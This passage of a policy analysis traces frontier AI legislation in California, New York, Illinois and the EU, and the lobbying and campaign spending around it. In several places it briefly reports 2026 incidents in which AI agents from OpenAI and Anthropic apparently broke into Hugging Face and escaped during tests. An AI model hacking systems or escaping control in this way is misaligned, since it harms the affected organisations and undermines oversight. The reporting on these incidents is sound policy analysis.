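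Before the veto, Newsom had heard opposition to the bill from OpenAI, trade associations and eight California Democrats in Congress, and support from more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. On the day of the veto, he also announced that Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, would help lead an expert group on frontier AI. Her selection is good evidence that he trusted a critic's judgement, but it doesn't show that lobbying by companies changed his mind.

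California's legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not overridden one in more than forty years. Wiener had to start again with a bill that Newsom would sign.

### SB 53

Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. In their final report, published in June 2025, they took no position on any bill, but recommended that frontier developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They also considered outside evaluation an important way to check companies' claims.

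SB 53 grew as it went through the legislature, unlike SB 1047, which had shrunk. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as only a statement of intent. In late February he added whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, both from SB 1047. In July he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, which he could present as the advice of the governor's own experts because they had by then recommended disclosure.

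He left out the duty of care, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the duty to be able to shut a model down. He also left out the requirement that operators of large computing clusters check their customers' identities. Developers would have 15 days to report incidents, instead of the 72 hours in SB 1047. The July version still required outside audits from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement in September, although the expert group had favoured outside evaluation.

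Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, before its final passage. CalChamber, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, although it no longer included a duty of care, audits or a regulator. It now mostly required developers to publish documents that the largest of them already produced, but the objection to a state requiring this remained. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and had asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements instead. After he signed it on 29 September 2025, OpenAI and Meta both made approving statements.

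### New York's rewrite after the vote

Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York's State Assembly, began making concessions before he introduced his bill, the RAISE Act. He told Government Technology that he had studied the reaction to SB 1047 and that "parts of the criticism were in good faith". His bill therefore created no new government body, but it did include outside audits and would have let the state's Attorney General go to court to halt unsafe development.

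Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version in March 2025, and the Senate passed it almost unanimously on 12 June, Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The final act does not require audits, but it is not clear when that requirement was removed. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed audits among the requirements of the bill that passed, which would mean that Governor Hochul's office negotiated their removal. However, eWeek may have been working from an earlier text.

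New York's procedure gives the governor unusual power over a bill after it passes. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the state constitution sets a deadline for the governor to act on a bill but none for legislators to send it to her. A bill passed in June can therefore stay unsigned until New Year's Eve. In the meantime, the governor can offer to sign it if legislators agree to pass a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first, in the new year. If they refuse, she can veto the original.

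In September the RAISE Act's sponsors welcomed Newsom's signing of SB 53, saying it showed that safeguards on advanced AI were "both necessary and possible" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025). The signing probably made a veto in New York less likely. SB 53 also gave Hochul a shorter text to ask for. In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that insiders no longer expected a veto but feared that industry pressure would weaken the bill. It listed the release ban among the parts at risk.

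Press reports in December said Hochul wanted to replace almost all of the RAISE Act with the language of SB 53. She and the legislature agreed on changes, and on 19 December she signed the original bill with a memo that, according to Cooley, made her signature conditional on them. The legislature finished passing the chapter amendment with those changes on 11 March 2026, and she signed it on 27 March.

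The amendment removed the release ban from the sponsors' bill, cut the maximum fines by 90% and delayed the law's start until January 2027. It also dropped the original test of a company's size, which was based on spending on computing power. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory thought to be training large models without any revenue, as an example of a company this test would have covered. Under the amended act, a company like that may still have to report incidents but is exempt from the heavier duties.

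But the sponsors got back much of what Hochul had proposed to remove. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, they kept more detailed safety plans, a higher fine for repeat violations and a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat maximum fine of $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but in the compromise the sponsors obtained $3 million for a second offence.

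The settlement also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, though Bores had deliberately left a new regulator out of his first draft. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the department has almost a decade of experience enforcing cybersecurity rules and now has broad power to write rules for frontier AI. Hochul may have found the office easy to accept because the department is part of her administration. If the department uses that power, its rules could matter more than the fines the sponsors gave up.

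Copying California made one part of the act stricter. The bill that passed in June counted a harm only if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq. The final act covers risks to more than 50 people.

Lawyers disagreed about how much of the original RAISE Act was left. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster thought that the core transparency requirements were largely intact, while Cooley called the amendment a substantial overhaul. Both descriptions are fair, because the amendment kept nearly everything that developers had to publish but removed the only clause that could have stopped a release.

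### How Illinois came to require audits

Illinois legislators considered two frontier AI bills in the spring of 2026. SB 3444 was a liability shield that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. SB 315 copied most of California's and New York's requirements and added yearly outside audits. OpenAI also supported SB 315, which the trade associations opposed, and it became law in July.

The legislature's regular session ends in May, so members had almost certainly voted before that summer's alarming incidents, including the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The incidents could at most have influenced the governor's decision to sign.

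More likely, audits had become easier to accept. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, but by 2026 an Illinois auditor could mostly check compliance with duties that developers already had in California and New York.

OpenAI also had its own reason to want an agreed model, because its "reverse federalism" proposal of June would make the three states' laws the national standard. A company that expects to have one set of rules everywhere may accept an audit in return. This is an inference from the order of events and OpenAI's public positions, but it does explain why the company broke with the trade associations, which gained nothing from the exchange.

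### What went first, and who decided

The table follows the main provisions through the five bills. The last column is a New York proposal from October 2026.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | RAISE Act 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard of care or release ban | Proposed; care standard weakened August 2024 | Dropped | Release ban proposed; dropped | Not restored | Partly restored, through court orders |
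| Outside audits | Proposed; made compulsory June 2024 | Proposed; dropped | Proposed; dropped | Restored | Restored |
| Specialist regulator | Proposed; dropped August 2024, duties moved to another agency | Dropped | Added during the bargaining | Attorney General enforces | Given more powers |
| Large fines | Proposed; limited August 2024 to harm or imminent threat | Weakened | Proposed; weakened | Not restored | Restored, charged by the day |
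| Published safety plan | Added August 2024 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Incident reports | Proposed, within 72 hours | Weakened to 15 days | Kept at 72 hours | Kept | Extended to automated AI research |

California's legislature removed from the state's bill the regulator, the perjury penalty and most fines that could apply before any harm occurred. The duty of care and the release ban stayed in the bill until the governor vetoed it. New York's bill also kept its release ban and large fines until it reached the governor. The requirements to publish safety plans stayed in throughout, and the dispute over incident reports was mainly about the deadline.

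Large majorities of legislators voted for a release ban in California and then in New York, and the governor removed it each time. The governors' influence went beyond the changes they made after passage. Bores gave up on creating a new regulator before he introduced his bill, and Wiener's first version of SB 53 contained almost nothing that Newsom could object to.

It is harder to say how much lobbyists influenced the governors. Some of the evidence on SB 1047 is direct. Anthropic made its requests in a public letter and later estimated that Wiener had accepted about half of them. The Assembly committee quoted CalChamber's complaint about the exemption, then described the amendment that addressed it, though not in the way CalChamber wanted. Calvin credited the other August 2024 changes only to unnamed "stakeholders", and often several groups had asked for the same change.

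In New York, the evidence that objections changed the bill is mostly timing. State records show that one group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year, and the Chamber of Progress had urged Hochul to veto the bill. She then cut the provisions the industry disliked most. But Trump had signed his order against state AI laws eight days before she signed the act, and she explained that she wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Any of these could have been enough to prompt the cuts, and the records don't show what Hochul would have done without the industry's lobbying.

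A later veto is slightly better evidence, although it did not concern a frontier bill. In November 2026 Hochul vetoed a bill, passed almost unanimously by the legislature, that would have required AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had warned her that the bill might be unconstitutional, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), and she cited possible constitutional problems among her reasons. That shared argument is stronger evidence of influence than timing alone. Still, compelled speech is an obvious problem with such a bill, and her own lawyers could have identified it independently.

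### The RAISE Act 2.0

By the autumn of 2026 Hochul was asking for more than she was willing to sign a year earlier. In September she said that the state might require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) described this as following California's lead while Congress failed to act. In November she launched a state programme for researchers at Binghamton University to test AI systems. The programme is a weak substitute for an audit, because the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

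Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would send state-licensed examiners into frontier developers and let the Attorney General ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's use in New York. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigned for SB 1047 under its earlier name, said that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only limited access and a few days. A licensed examiner would be in a better position because the company would have to cooperate.

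Much of this bill would restore what the sponsors gave up in 2025. It would require yearly outside audits, according to PYMNTS. It would cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. That would again cover some companies with no revenue, though only very well-funded ones. The maximum fines would stay at the amended act's $1 million and $3 million but apply daily, so after ten days they would reach the $10 million and $30 million that Hochul had removed.

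Other parts are new. Developers would have to assess their risks every 90 days and tell the state each quarter how far they had automated their own research, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. The office in the Department of Financial Services could also limit the computing power a developer used for training or automated research if it thought this necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. SB 1047 had nothing comparable, even in its strictest version. A company that accepted audits in Illinois could object to this limit without contradicting itself, because an official would decide how fast it could build its next model.

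The sponsors may also find the compute limits useful as a concession. In early November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee, and New York's two-year legislative term ends in December, so they will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January. If it passes, the governor will have the same opportunity to ask for a chapter amendment.

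## Objections to the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has several of the powers that the sponsors of the RAISE Act 2.0 want for New York. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce large-scale risks as well as describe them, and it allows officials to take a model off the market. The Act applies directly in all 27 member states, so Europe has had no equivalent of the American fight over preemption. The First Amendment does not apply there. EU law protects free expression, but in 2016 the EU's highest court upheld health warnings covering 65 per cent of the front and back of cigarette packets, and a developer would struggle to persuade that court that requiring a safety report goes too far. Companies that object to the European rules therefore need arguments that do not depend on American constitutional law.

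### What developers must do and what the Commission can do

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Companies whose models have systemic risk must also notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 55* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires these companies to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and its hardware from hackers.

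Like SB 1047's duty of care, the article's duty to mitigate does not specify how much risk may remain.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request changes. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine.

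The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million, even a laboratory that sells almost nothing. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks €600 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation. If that developer cared only about money, it would skip a €5 million testing programme only if its chance of paying the full fine were below 0.83 per cent. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

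The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Officials evaluating a model can demand access to its weights and make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. The Commission chooses any outside experts and considers whether they have had contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months. Developers therefore cannot choose a lenient evaluator, as they could under most of the American schemes.

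The Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the provider appears to have broken the Act. It does not need a judge's approval first, although the provider can go to court afterwards. This power is much closer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders than to Anthropic's draft for Congress.

### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

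The Commission's first proposal for the Act, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for these models. Spain, which chaired the member states' negotiations in late 2023, proposed stricter rules for the most powerful ones.

On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing the European Union's proposed rules for general-purpose AI. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Under their proposal, developers would publish model cards describing what their models could do. Authorities would initially impose no sanctions and could do so later only after repeated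 breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

The three governments argued that the risks lay in applications of AI, not in the technology itself. Andrew Ng made the same argument against SB 1047 a year later, and in both cases it is weak when applied to catastrophic misuse. The governments' paper also partly departed from this principle, since a compulsory model card is a rule about the model. Their objection to untested norms was fairer, because in 2023 no regulator had experience with rules of this kind.

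Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, gave a more commercial reason, saying Europe had to regulate applications instead of technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". Jascha Bareis's essay *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) attributes the three governments' position to pressure from the developers Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Bareis was campaigning for stricter rules and gives little direct evidence of this, but both companies had an obvious interest in the outcome.

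The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the three governments wanted the code to cover small providers as well as large ones. This complicates the idea that they were simply protecting their own companies. An earlier proposal would have bound only the large, mostly American providers, and the governments feared that customers would then trust the exempt European companies less. However, a code without sanctions would have placed little burden on those companies.

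In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties, with heavier ones for models trained using more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold probably spared Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's models at the time. France, Germany and Italy also got something close to two of their requests. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission could not fine them for the first year.

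### Meta, xAI and the Code of Practice

The Commission published that code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts had written it over about nine months, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a developer must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept and go ahead with a model only if the risk stays below that level. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, a longer deadline than New York's, which applies to fewer thefts.

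*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Kaplan was right that the code goes beyond the Act in at least one respect. The code generally requires developers to have outside experts test their most capable models, while Article 55 does not mention outside experts. In principle this did not matter to Meta, because the code is voluntary and a company can comply with the Act in another way. But officials can easily come to judge every company by a voluntary code. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described outside testing as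 an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the code harmful to innovation and said the copyright rules went too far. So the company accepted the part about catastrophic risk and rejected the parts about documentation and copyright. This fits its lawsuit against California's AB 2013. In both places xAI seems to care more about keeping its training data private than about avoiding safety duties. Refusing the chapters did not free it from the Act's own rules on copyright and training-data summaries.

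Civil society groups complained that companies had too much influence over the code. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, objected that the drafters had held separate workshops with model developers but given most other participants fewer chances to speak. The workshops can be defended on practical grounds, since the drafters needed to know how developers test their models. But they also gave companies a chance to argue for lighter duties, and the groups could reasonably have asked for equal access.

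The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in March 2025, made it optional for developers to assess some risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that a code should not narrow a law they had passed. Meta had the opposite complaint, that the code went beyond the Act. Both complaints had some basis, because the drafters had to turn a few broad sentences in the Act into detailed instructions.

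### The call for a pause and the Omnibus

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code appeared, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules, and wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The next day, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. Mistral announced on 10 July that it would sign the code, and so follow the frontier rules it had just asked to delay.

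In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a partial delay to the AI Act through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
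| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus therefore delayed some high-risk rules by 16 months and others by 12, and left the frontier duties on schedule. The Commission's official text of the Act, which marks the Omnibus's changes, shows none to the articles on fines or on withdrawing models. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

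The companies had a good argument for delaying the high-risk rules. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, explained that the burden was heavier than expected because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the bodies that would check compliance. Manufacturers could hardly prepare for those checks without the standards. The argument did not apply to frontier developers, who had the code of practice and mostly signed it. Political pressure to help European industry probably mattered too, but the companies did not get the broader pause they had asked for.

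### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission abandoned a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which it had put forward in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, a court could in some cases have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

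On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its yearly work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no foreseeable agreement, and it formally did so that October. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, opposed the decision and said it would benefit large technology companies. The announcement came on the day that US Vice-President JD Vance criticised European technology rules at a summit in Paris. His speech probably did not cause the withdrawal, since the Commission prepares the programme well in advance. Industry and several governments had also doubted that the directive was necessary.

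The withdrawn proposal was not meant to cover cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then decided to act on it, such as a terrorist following a model's instructions for making a weapon. Its withdrawal therefore matters less for catastrophic harm of that kind than for damage an AI system causes itself.

A revised Product Liability Directive has some of the same effects. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes software companies liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. Only individuals can claim, so a business that lost money in a cyberattack would have to rely on national law.

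### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, started by asking companies for information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some questions were about safety and outside evaluation. Others went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

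The summer's incidents gave the Office its first serious case. On 31 July Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that, although the companies had filed incident reports, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Office had just sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe.

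In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information. Four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, fines or orders to withdraw a model under the frontier rules.

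Any case would have to deal with an ambiguity in the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, yet Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks from "development". If an unreleased model escapes during a test, a company can cite the definition to argue that the Act doesn't apply, and the Commission can cite Article 55 to argue that it does. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

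Some critics think the Commission is too cautious. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three advocacy groups asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market withdrawals. The groups also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Checking those declarations requires staff, and earlier in 2026 only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Soares reports that the Digital SME Alliance, a trade association of small technology companies, also complained of Europe's "silence" after the Hugging Face attack. Opponents of American bills often say they are protecting small companies like these.

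### The same objections under different law

Companies complained about vagueness in both Europe and the United States, although the European code is far more detailed than SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard. The extra detail clarified parts of the law, but it also opened the code to Meta's complaint that the drafters had gone beyond the Act. Anthropic had worried in 2024 that detailed rules would lock in poor practices. A legislature that makes its rules less vague usually makes the problems of detailed rules worse, and vice versa.

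Opponents of the EU's rules also argue that regulation harms competitiveness. American companies warn about China, while European ones worry about the United States as well. The argument is weaker in Europe because the Act also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so Mistral and OpenAI have the same duties there. A European company can still object that it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Some evidence also suggests that regulation keeps products away from Europeans. Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it withheld new image-processing Llama models from the EU in 2024, though its main dispute with regulators at the time was about using personal data for training.

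The patchwork argument mostly doesn't apply to frontier models in the EU, since one law and one regulator cover the whole bloc. A weaker complaint is that the AI Act overlaps with the EU's rules on privacy, copyright and online platforms. OpenAI's behaviour suggests that its objection to a patchwork of laws in the US was at least partly sincere. It signed the whole European code, and in 2025 it asked California to accept compliance with European arrangements in place of a separate state regime. A company that only wanted to avoid safety duties would have had little reason to offer that. Its signature is weaker evidence that it likes the European rules, because they would have bound it anyway.

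The constitutional arguments about speech are also absent in Europe, but xAI still resists disclosing its training data there and declined to sign the relevant chapters. In California, it relies on the First Amendment to oppose disclosure. For xAI, at least, the amendment seems to be more a legal argument than the motive for its opposition.

Another objection to the EU's rules, with no exact American counterpart, is that a foreign regulator is imposing them. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would give him another example. Most companies that make frontier models are American, so even a fair regulator would investigate mainly American companies. A better test of bias will be whether the Commission treats the French company Mistral the same way after a comparable incident.

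## Lobbying, campaign money and party politics

Almost no change to the AI Act would resolve Trump's complaint that Europe targets American companies. Much of the opposition inside the United States is just as hard to resolve by redrafting a bill, because it comes from commercial interest, a belief that regulation holds back useful technology, fear of losing to China, and party loyalty.

### What a delay costs a developer

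Companies seldom cite profit when they oppose a law. When Meta announced a political committee for California in August 2025, its policy executive Brian Rice said that the state's regulation could "stifle innovation" and "block AI progress". AI companies still have a clear financial interest. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political money, puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

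A delay would cost such a company far more than paperwork. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $2.5 billion in 45 days. If a suspended model earned half of that, a 45-day order would cost more than $1.2 billion, enough to pay for several hundred audits. This may be why developers resisted release bans much harder than they resisted audits.

The best reply to commercial opposition is that a developer's profits don't reflect most of the harm a catastrophe would do to other people. But a company with a financial interest can still be right, as Andreessen Horowitz was about fine-tuning in SB 1047. Supporters of regulation can have commercial motives too. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on a campaign network that Anthropic helps to fund, reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its own business.

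### The belief that regulation costs lives

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The same year, his partner Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would oppose candidates who wanted to "choke off important technologies". Free-market groups such as the R Street Institute hold a milder version of this view. The policies Andreessen believes in would also benefit his investments, so nobody outside the firm can tell how much each contributes to his position.

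The belief has some historical support. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring drug companies to prove their products worked had cut the number of new American drugs by more than half. Patients who die waiting for a drug are much harder to notice than patients killed by a bad one, so regulators may be too cautious.

If frontier models led to treatments that save 120,000 lives a year, a rule that delayed those treatments by a month would result in 10,000 more deaths. The rule would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of a disaster killing 10 million people by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, so Andreessen's argument is strong against long delays, but it is weak against requiring a published safety plan or an incident report, which need not delay anything. Some of the most useful scientific AI is also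 far too small for these laws to cover. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, took a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations to train.

### The race with China

In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". Republican leaders in Congress, technology investors and trade associations likewise argue that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the most powerful models will belong to a hostile government and the world will be no safer.

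A law's effect on this race depends on how long it delays American developers. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. An order that stopped every leading American developer for 45 days would use up about a fifth of that lead. Stopping one developer would use up less, and requiring a quarterly report would use up almost none. Requiring developers to protect model weights from theft should even help preserve the lead.

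Supporters of regulation often point out that China regulates AI too. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to put many public chatbots through a security assessment, but it is largely concerned with political content. China could keep those rules and still move faster on dangerous capabilities, which weakens the supporters' argument.

The administration's own conduct is a better reason to doubt that it considers a few months decisive in the race with China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped by then. Officials have defended such sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. Yet computing power probably affects the race more than a safety report does. In September 2026 the United States also announced a channel with China for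 discussing AI incidents, Reuters reported, so the two governments can apparently cooperate on safety while competing.

The China argument is much stronger against the computing limits in the RAISE Act 2.0, because an official who delayed an American developer's training by a year could erase the entire US lead over China.

### Party loyalty

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal this "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In September 2026 he signed an accord in which developers promised to accept outside auditors, which Biden's order had not required. Unlike Biden's reporting requirement, the accord was voluntary, but Trump's support for it suggests that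 Republicans objected to the order partly because it was Biden's.

However, party is a poor guide to who opposes a particular bill. Newsom, Hochul and Lofgren are Democrats, while Hawley and Utah's Fiefia are Republicans. Politicians also change position when voters do. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the future "epicenter of AI development". A year later he announced a halt to new permits for data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*), but he still lost his seat.

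### Trade associations and lobbyists

A company can oppose a bill through a trade association without putting its own name on a letter. Several associations that opposed SB 1047 in spring 2024 had large AI companies as members. A legislator who reads an association's letter cannot tell which members asked for it or whether any disagreed.

A 1995 federal law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which issues or bills they lobbied on. They do not have to report which side they took or how much they spent on each bill, so a filing can show that a developer lobbied on the FRONTIER Act without showing whether it supported or opposed the bill.

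The campaign group Issue One counted 307 federal lobbyists hired by Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (The Reform Compass, *Paying for Power*, 2026). Many of them will have worked on chips, taxes and other matters unrelated to AI safety.

### What the super PACs raised and spent

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Many super PACs have an affiliated nonprofit, which can run advertisements about issues and usually does not have to name its donors.

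Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network seeking lighter regulation of AI, started in August 2025. It wants one national framework that overrides stricter state laws. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that its organisers copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to reward allies in both parties and punish critics. Leading the Future's affiliates include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

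The main committee reported receipts of $50.3 million to the FEC for 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Four people gave nearly all of it: Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network claimed more than $140 million in April. That figure included affiliated groups, and outsiders cannot check the nonprofit's share.

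The Brockmans later cancelled a second gift of $25 million after criticism from OpenAI employees who wanted stricter rules, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει*, a Greek report based on MarketWatch.

Meta mostly built its own committees for state elections. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* reports that the company committed $65 million to targeting state lawmakers who support AI regulation. These committees do not report to the FEC. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, reported only $1.9 million in spending by late June and described the two largest committees, which held $65 million between them, as dormant.

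On the other side, the Public First network supports stricter rules and a larger role for the states. Its super PACs had reported raising $12.9 million, according to Citation Needed's 22 October count, including about $3.2 million from Anthropic's chief executive and employees. Anthropic has also disclosed a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that money it gave the nonprofit could not be spent on elections.

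Three counts of each side's spending on federal races differ. UA.News reported CNBC's count in *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* and the tracker PaidForPolitics' count in *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* (2026). The latest count is in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| Count | Date | For lighter or uniform rules | For stricter rules |
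| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNBC, in UA.News | To 20 October | About $34 million | $39 million |
| PaidForPolitics, in UA.News | End of October | About $36 million | About $25.6 million |
| NDTV Profit | After the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by Public First's own figures |

The counts probably differ in which groups they include and whether they cover spending other than advertising for or against named candidates. None of them suggests that anti-regulation donors spent unopposed.

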